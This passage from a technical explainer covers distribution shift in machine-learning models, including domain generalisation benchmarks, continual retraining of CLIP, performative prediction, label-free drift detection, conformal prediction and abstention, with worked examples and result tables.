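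These are large gains, but someone has to identify the groups beforehand. Arjovsky and colleagues also showed that, under some technical conditions, minimising the worst loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a reweighted mixture of the known environments. If cows are usually on grass in every environment, they will be in any mixture too, so the model still learns to use the grass.

### Does special training beat ordinary training?

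By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for making models work well in unseen environments, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched or beat the best results on all seven datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who tunes a method on data from the "unseen" environment uses information that would be unavailable before deployment.

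Special methods may perform poorly because they give up too much accuracy on the training data. The error in a new environment equals the training error plus the gap between the two, and a penalty that narrows the gap can raise the training error by more than it reduces the gap. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes applying the penalty only to the extent that it does not raise the training error, and reports results that support this explanation.

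Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. For their test, MMDG-Bench, they trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods. They tuned every method in the same way, using only data from the training environments. The table below shows accuracies in per cent. The third column is the plain average of the eight special methods' scores, and the last column is for a model trained directly on data from the new setting.

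| Task | Ordinary training | Average special method | Best special method | Trained on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen | 59.8 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons, with one type unseen | 68.9 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults in new operating conditions | 69.9 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in a new dataset | 65.6 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

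Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which seems fair for sentiment but less so for motor faults. One method, MOOSA, beat ordinary training in all four rows, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. However, a developer could not have known in advance which method to pick. MBCD was the best method in kitchens but the worst on motors, where it did slightly worse than ordinary training. In every row, the best special method scored closer to ordinary training than to the model trained on the new setting.

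Broad training data helped much more with recognising actions by humans, animals and cartoons than with recognising kitchen actions. The largest CLIP model in the study, with no training on the benchmark, recognised 91.1% of the former and 33.0% of the kitchen actions, which are presumably much rarer in captioned web images.

Results on data ordered by date are similar. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) trained models on earlier periods and tested them on later ones. Invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training on yearbook portraits, averaging 94.5% against 88.5%, but was 1 to 7 points worse on five other datasets, including CLEAR's photographs.

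### Updating a deployed model

The simplest way to update a model is to retrain it from scratch at regular intervals on all the data collected so far, but this takes a lot of compute for large models. Continuing to train the existing model on new data takes less, but the model often loses what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this with replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones.

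Both methods usually need fresh labels or captions. Test-time adaptation doesn't, because it adjusts the model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in deployment. Many networks contain layers that rescale internal signals using averages recorded during training. If a clinic's photographs are all dimmer than the training photographs, those averages are wrong, and the software can recalculate them from the clinic's photographs. Some methods also adjust the network to make its predictions on new inputs more confident.

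Test-time adaptation can help when the inputs have changed in a simple way, but a network that is wrong about most of the new inputs may become more confident in the same mistakes. Recalculated averages can also cause errors if one category dominates the recent inputs. Because test-time adaptation uses only unlabelled data, it can't correct for a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Retraining CLIP year by year

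*TiC-CLIP*, by researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, is the most detailed comparison of retraining and continued training for vision-language models. The researchers dated 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from the web, covering 2014 to 2022, using the first Common Crawl snapshot in which each pair appeared. For 10,000 Flickr images, these dates were reasonably close to the true upload dates.

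The researchers first checked whether older models had gone out of date. The main test was retrieval, in which a model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. OpenAI's CLIP models, with training data up to 2020, did about 8% worse on pairs from 2021–22 than newer open versions trained on data up to 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19 and small for pictures from Flickr. On ImageNet's categories, the older models were only about 1% behind overall, but 4% or 7% behind on motor vehicles (the paper gives both figures).

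The newer models had also trained on pages from Common Crawl, the source of the test, which could have given them an advantage. But they did about equally well on old and new pairs, while OpenAI's models did clearly worse on the new ones, so a general advantage can't explain the whole difference. The difference didn't show up on standard robustness tests such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones.

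The researchers then simulated a developer who receives a new batch of data each year from 2016 to 2022, with the first batch including everything earlier. If training on one year's data takes an amount of compute C, training from scratch each year on all the data so far takes C in the first year, 2C in the second, and so on up to 7C in the seventh, or 28C in total. Continuing from the previous year's model with a fixed budget of C each year takes 7C, a quarter as much. The study's two smaller datasets have only four batches, so the totals are 10C and 4C, the 2.5-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract.

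These results are for the middle-sized version of the dataset with one of the two largest budgets. The retrieval scores are averages over the seven yearly models, and the ImageNet accuracy is for the last model.

| Method | Total cost | ImageNet | Retrieval, earlier years | Retrieval, same year | Retrieval, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch each year | 28C | 53.6% | 64.3% | 58.6% | 41.8% |
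| Continued, replaying all old data | 7C | 48.9% | 62.1% | 57.3% | 41.2% |
| The same, with more computing | About 10.6C | 53.0% | 63.0% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| Continued, replaying a limited sample | 7C | 47.7% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 41.4% |
| Continued, new data only | 7C | 44.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% | 41.1% |

Continued training that replayed all the old data scored within about two points of training from scratch on retrieval, using a quarter of the computing. It was 4.7 points behind on ImageNet, but about 50% more computing nearly closed that gap, and it still used 2.7 times less than training from scratch. Without replay, the model did just as well on the current year and later ones, but almost 12 points worse on earlier years. Replaying a sample of old data no larger than one year's batch prevented most of this forgetting.

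No method, including training from scratch, did well on later years. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the average for later years depends mostly on the earliest models, which had the least training data. Still, a model just trained using 7C of compute would start to go out of date as soon as the next year's data arrived.

How developers filter the data matters too. Many use an existing CLIP model to keep only images that match their captions well. In *TiC-CLIP*, such a filter raised scores on standard benchmarks by 6%, but it kept proportionally more old data and lowered scores on the dated retrieval tasks by over 5%. A developer who chose the filter by its benchmark scores would have ended up with a model less suited to recent data.

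### How much old data should a model learn from?

Replaying all the old examples makes sense when they are still correct. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, developers have to decide how far back the training data should go. A long window includes outdated examples, while a short one contains too few examples to average out the noise.

A simple case shows how to balance the two. Suppose a clinic wants to predict next month's value of some quantity whose true level rises by δ each month. Each month's measurement has random error with variance σ², and the prediction is the average of the last n months. Those months are on average (n + 1)/2 months older than the one to predict, so the prediction is too low by δ(n + 1)/2, on average. Its expected squared error, leaving out next month's own noise, is

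δ²(n + 1)²/4 + σ²/n

The first term grows with the length of the window and the second shrinks. If δ is 1 and σ is 6, the error is 37 with one month of data, 15.25 with four months and 45.25 with twelve. Four months is the best choice. If the level rises a quarter as fast, the best window is about ten months. So the best window length depends on how fast the world is changing compared with how noisy the data is.

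Developers can give some data inside a window more weight than the rest. Liu and colleagues find the same trade-off when averaging models from different periods. Spreading weight evenly over the periods reduces variance, while concentrating it on the periods most like the future reduces bias. Their method uses past trends to estimate which periods will most resemble the future. The method beat ordinary training on later data from yearbooks (96.0% against 88.5%), satellite images (62.5% against 59.8%) and CLEAR's ten categories (83.2% against 81.2%).

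Late labels make every window older. If labels arrive L months late, the most recent usable month is L months further back, and the squared error becomes

δ²(L + (n + 1)/2)² + σ²/n

With δ = 1, σ = 6 and a delay of three months, the best window is three months, but the error is 37, more than twice what it is without the delay. Delays can also make the available labels unrepresentative. A bank may learn within months that a borrower has defaulted, but it takes years to learn that another has repaid in full. If it trains a model only on loans with known outcomes, recent defaults will be over-represented.

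Forgetting is a reason to keep more old data than this calculation suggests. A four-month window that ends in September contains no winter, so a flu model trained on it would have to learn about winter again every year. Rare events, such as a pandemic, may not recur for decades. Replay can preserve what a model learned about such events, but it also preserves any outdated labels that developers haven't corrected.

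A related choice is how often to retrain. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compare an old model's accuracy in a given year with that of a model trained on that year's data, much as the excess loss does for language models. They count how many years the old model keeps at least a chosen fraction of the newer one's accuracy. On satellite images, models updated each year with new data stayed above this threshold for an average of 5.1 years after their last update, but the threshold was only 60%. Few hospitals or banks would accept losing up to 40% of a model's accuracy, and a stricter threshold would give a shorter period. The comparison also needs labelled data from each later year, so it can help set a retraining schedule but can't warn of a sudden change.

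### When the model changes its own data

A model can also cause change itself, because predictions often influence what they predict, as when a diagnosis changes how a patient behaves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study what happens when developers keep retraining in this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default. The higher rate is harder to pay, so it makes default more likely.

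Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. The bank's first model predicts 10%, the bank sets its rates accordingly, and 15% default. A model retrained on the new data predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After the next retraining, 18.75% default. To the bank, this looks like drift in its customers. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 20%, where the predicted and actual rates agree. If each extra point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would go from 10% to 22% to 36.4% and keep rising until the model predicted that everyone would default.

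Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to settle. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after the model is deployed. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced. Retraining is certain to settle on a single model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data reacts to the model, in that changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution by at most ε. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. The proof shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks every round, and all starting points lead to the same model. In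 the lending example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance from 20%.

When the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it can also go back and forth forever. For example, suppose an app predicts whether a road will be clear. If it predicts a clear road, drivers crowd onto the road and cause a jam. The retrained app then predicts a jam, drivers stay away, and the road is clear again.

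The researchers also simulated credit scoring with records of 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of ten recorded facts, such as how many credit lines they had open, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but failed to settle when they could change a lot. The records were real, but a formula determined how applicants reacted, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show how strongly real borrowers respond.

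Settling also doesn't guarantee a good result. At 20%, the bank's predictions match the actual default rate, so a held-out test would reveal no problem, yet the bank's own interest rates cause half of the defaults. Predicting zero risk for everyone would keep defaults at 10%. It would even have a lower average squared error (0.10 rather than 0.16), because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer people default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settled model is close to the best one when predictions affect the data only weakly and the loss meets some further conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where the settled model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and one where retraining leads to the worst possible model.

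The condition does not apply directly to deep networks, because their loss usually lacks the simple bowl shape that the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the problem so that the data depends on the network's predictions rather than its parameters. This is also more realistic, since borrowers respond to the interest rate they are offered, not to the parameters of the bank's model.

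## Can failure be noticed before correct answers are available?

Retraining and checking a model both require correct answers, which often arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). Meanwhile the model keeps producing predictions in the usual format, whether they are right or wrong. When this happens in medicine, *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "silent failure".

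Researchers look for warning signs in the new inputs and the model's outputs, which are available immediately. This can't reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but many harmful shifts do change the inputs.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test estimates how easily chance could explain the difference between two sets of numbers. A photograph contains thousands of numbers, so developers usually summarise it first. One convenient summary is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to its K categories. The test then takes four steps:

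1. Run the classifier on held-out old images and on new images, and record the K probabilities for each image.
2. For each category, find the largest gap Z between the old and new samples in the share of images whose probability is at or below some cutoff. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Calculate a p-value for each category, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
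4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false-alarm rate the developer accepts. Dividing by K, the Bonferroni correction, allows for the fact that K tests give chance K opportunities.

Suppose a classifier gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.3 or less for 80% of old X-rays and 65% of new ones. If no other cutoff gives a larger gap, Z is 0.15. With 100 X-rays in each sample, chance would produce a gap this large about 21% of the time, so there is no alarm. With 1,000 in each, it would happen less than once in a billion times.

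In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of summarising images to detect shifts. They simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, for example by adding noise or rotating the images. Testing the classifier's probabilities worked best overall. The table shows how often this test detected a shift at a 5% significance level.

| Size of shift | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
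|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A model can still be accurate when the test raises an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues also used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle around each object and gave it views from the other half. The test raised an alarm, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also raised an alarm for MNIST, although its makers had tried to match the training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, which makes no practical difference. Such alarms are more common with larger samples, because the test can then detect differences too small to matter.

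Harmful changes can also pass unnoticed. Every model tested was less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new CIFAR-10 test images collected by Recht and colleagues. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier's outputs on batches of 50 of these images. The test raised an alarm in 12% of runs, barely more than the 10% they allowed for false alarms.

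### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can try to estimate the new accuracy instead of testing for any change. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, where confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If a model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, which makes this estimate too high.

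Garg and colleagues, who proved that no estimate can work for every shift, also proposed a method that corrects for some of this overconfidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 old examples. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.7, and then counts how many new examples exceed it. If 820 of 1,000 new examples do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

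*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far off such estimates are. On CIFAR-10.1, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 4.8 points on average and the threshold method by 1.3. On one set of Amazon reviews with a changed mix of subgroups, average confidence did better, missing by 3.7 points while the threshold method missed by 5.9. The paper's own method uses the scores a network calculates before it converts them to probabilities. One version was off by only 1.2 and 1.0 points on these two tests, but by 6.6 on artificially damaged images, where the threshold method was off by 3.9. The best CIFAR-10 model lost about three points on the new images in CIFAR-10.1, so errors of this size could easily make an estimate miss a real drop or show one that never happened.

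Agreement between models offers another estimate. Miller and colleagues had found that models' accuracies on old and new data often lie close to a line. The rates at which pairs of models give the same answer often lie close to that same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of old inputs and 70% of new ones, and another pair on 90% and 82%. The line through these points is

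new rate = 1.2 × old rate − 26

so a model with 85% accuracy on the old data should have about 76% on the new. The method fails when the models share the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers.

In the broadest comparison of such methods, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is 1 if the estimates rank the models correctly, 0 if they are unrelated to the true order and −1 if they reverse it. They count a method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7.

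| Dataset | What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage, such as blur | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual rooms and poses | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
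| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The agreement method worked on 20 of the 29 datasets and the threshold method on 19. Artificial damage, which earlier research had used most, was one of the easier cases. Agreement probably failed on Camelyon17 because, as Miller and colleagues had found, accuracy at the new hospitals isn't linearly related to accuracy at the old ones.

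The methods did worst when the test data contained only a group for which a shortcut feature fails. In a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, so models often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. An accuracy estimate based on confidence then counts these mistakes as correct. When Yu and colleagues tested on one category of picture at a time, with no such shortcut, the methods worked about as well as usual.

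Rank correlation can also be high when the estimates are too inaccurate to warn of failure. If every estimate were 20 points too high, the correlation would still be 1. The developer could choose the best model but might not notice that all the models had become unusable.

### Monitoring disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, is meant to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. It relies on the fact that many versions of a classifier can fit the old data about equally well. These versions mostly make the same predictions on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones, and when two versions make different predictions for the same input, at least one is wrong.

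D3M trains a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible settings, so the software can draw many versions of it cheaply. For a batch of m inputs, it calculates

φ = the largest value, over the versions k, of (1/m) × Σᵢ 1[version k and the main model disagree on xᵢ]

Before deployment, developers calculate φ for many batches of old inputs. During deployment, they calculate it for each new batch, and D3M raises an alarm if φ is higher than it was in, say, 90% of the old batches. D3M doesn't require labels or the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

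The next table shows how often three methods detected shifts that had lowered accuracy, using batches of 50. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and extra training during deployment.

| Harmful shift | Test on outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

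Nguyen and colleagues also monitored a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018, and it did nearly as well on later ones. D3M correctly raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on patients of other ages, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. But D3M's results varied between runs, and its detection rate on the heart disease records had a standard deviation of 33 points.

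The method assumes that the right label for each input stays the same, so it isn't designed to detect a new definition of hypertension. Its theoretical guarantee also never applies in practice. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the model's error must have risen if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change and ε is the model's error on old data. But the inputs on which two models disagree are themselves such a set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ, which is too little to meet the condition. An alarm therefore shows that the old data no longer determine the answers, which is a good reason to check the model but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

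### Has the world changed, or only the records?

Some shifts in the inputs come from faulty software. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming company that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, more of them will probably leave. But if the software fails to match subscribers with their listening records, it may fill in zeros, and the data will show the same drop even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The company may need to retrain the model in the first case and should repair the software in the second.

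Confusing the two also spoils estimates of performance. Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught and runs from 0 to 1. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of subscribers has changed. Optimal transport, as they used it, matches new records with old ones and assumes that only the recorded features have changed. These are the average errors in the estimated score:

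| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the listening records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, assuming no change gave the smallest error.

Their solution is to recreate both changes in old data that already has labels. For instance, the developer can use logs to find how often the software failed to match a record, then introduce the same fault into the old records. The developer next reweights those records to resemble the current subscribers, using only features that the fault did not affect, and scores the model on the result. With missing values in the streaming data, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared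 with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The developer can also estimate how much a repair would help by repeating the calculation without the fault.

In a 12-week simulation with several faults at once, one fault affected many subscribers but was hardly worth repairing, while a change in how the software recorded payment types did much more harm. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. All the faults were simulated, and most of the tests assumed that engineers had already identified them.

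### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains how it works with any model. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay. It takes 99 past patients whose records were not used to train the model and sorts the prediction errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is two days and the model predicts five days for a new patient, the set is three to seven days.

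The guarantee comes from counting. If the 99 old patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, however bad the model is, but a bad model gives wider sets. For a classifier, the set is a list of labels, so a wide container might get "cup or bowl".

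Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but data from before and after a shift usually aren't. The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 95% of cows in the old photographs are on grass and the rest are on sand, and the sets contain the right answer for 92% of the cows on grass and 52% of those on sand. The overall rate is 90%, but it falls to 72% if half of the cows are later on sand. Reweighting the old examples can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if developers know the weights, and *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) cites a similar method for label shift.

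Gibbs and Candès drop these assumptions and adjust the sets as results come in. Let α be the miss rate that the user wants and αₜ the setting at step t, where a lower setting gives wider sets. After each prediction,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels out nine hits. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

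average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(Tγ), with t = T

If the setting falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, which pushes the setting back up. Something similar happens above 1, so the numerator stays small while the denominator grows. This guarantee holds for any data but takes time to become useful. If the setting starts at 0.1, the miss rate is certain to be within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 1.8 after 10,000. The method can also meet its target with sets too wide to be useful.

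Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive version of conformal prediction on county vote totals for Joe Biden in the 2020 US election, ordering the counties by time zone to imitate election night. The hit rate of ordinary conformal prediction dropped well below 90% when the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive version's hit rate stayed close to 90%. But the adaptive version needs the right answer after every prediction. They left delayed answers as an open problem, so the method doesn't help a bank that waits months to learn about fraud.

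### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain when it is unsure, as Google's eye-disease system did when it rejected a fifth of the photographs from Thai clinics. Suppose a classifier is confident on 80% of inputs and wrong on 3% of those, but wrong on 30% of the rest. Its error rate is 8.4% if it answers every input, but 3% if it leaves the uncertain ones to staff. The share of inputs it declines is also a useful warning sign, since measuring it requires no labels.

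Language models vary greatly in how readily they decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 41% wrongly and declined only about 6%.

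A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, though. On a later version of Artificial Analysis's list, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43. That means about 24% of its answers were wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%.

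Abstention helps only if the model is less confident where it is wrong. A model that learned before 2023 that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain may still give that answer with high confidence.

### What a few fresh labels add

Checking even a small random sample can reveal failures that no amount of unlabelled data would. For example, the spam filter's error rate rises from 2% to 12% when its user no longer wants shop newsletters. If the user checks 100 random messages each month and treats six or more mistakes as an alarm, a false alarm will occur in about 1.5% of months when nothing has changed. After the change, the check will raise an alarm about 98% of the time. It is much worse at detecting small changes, and would detect a rise from 2% to 4% only about 21% of the time.

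The labeled sample has to be random, because labels that arrive by themselves, such as customers' complaints, mostly concern mistakes that people noticed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the new examples that a second classifier most easily distinguishes from the old ones. They could tell fairly well whether a shift was harmful by labeling only a hundredth to a thousandth of the new examples, but accuracy on the selected examples can be much lower than accuracy overall.

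Labels also make the other methods more useful. The software that Fernández-Narro and colleagues describe shows how the inputs have drifted and tests models on labelled data from each period, so users can see whether accuracy fell when the inputs drifted. When Leest and colleagues added current labels to their reweighting, the average error in the estimated benefit of a repair fell from 0.47 to 0.27 points of accuracy across 12 datasets with missing values. Since recent scores usually predict the next score better than old ones, a small labelled sample from this month may be more useful than a large one from several years ago.

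Fresh labels are easiest to get when someone can determine the answer by examining the input, as with an email or an X-ray. But nobody can label this month's subscribers by whether they will leave next month. For predictions about the future, a company has to rely on indirect signs of failure until the outcomes are known.
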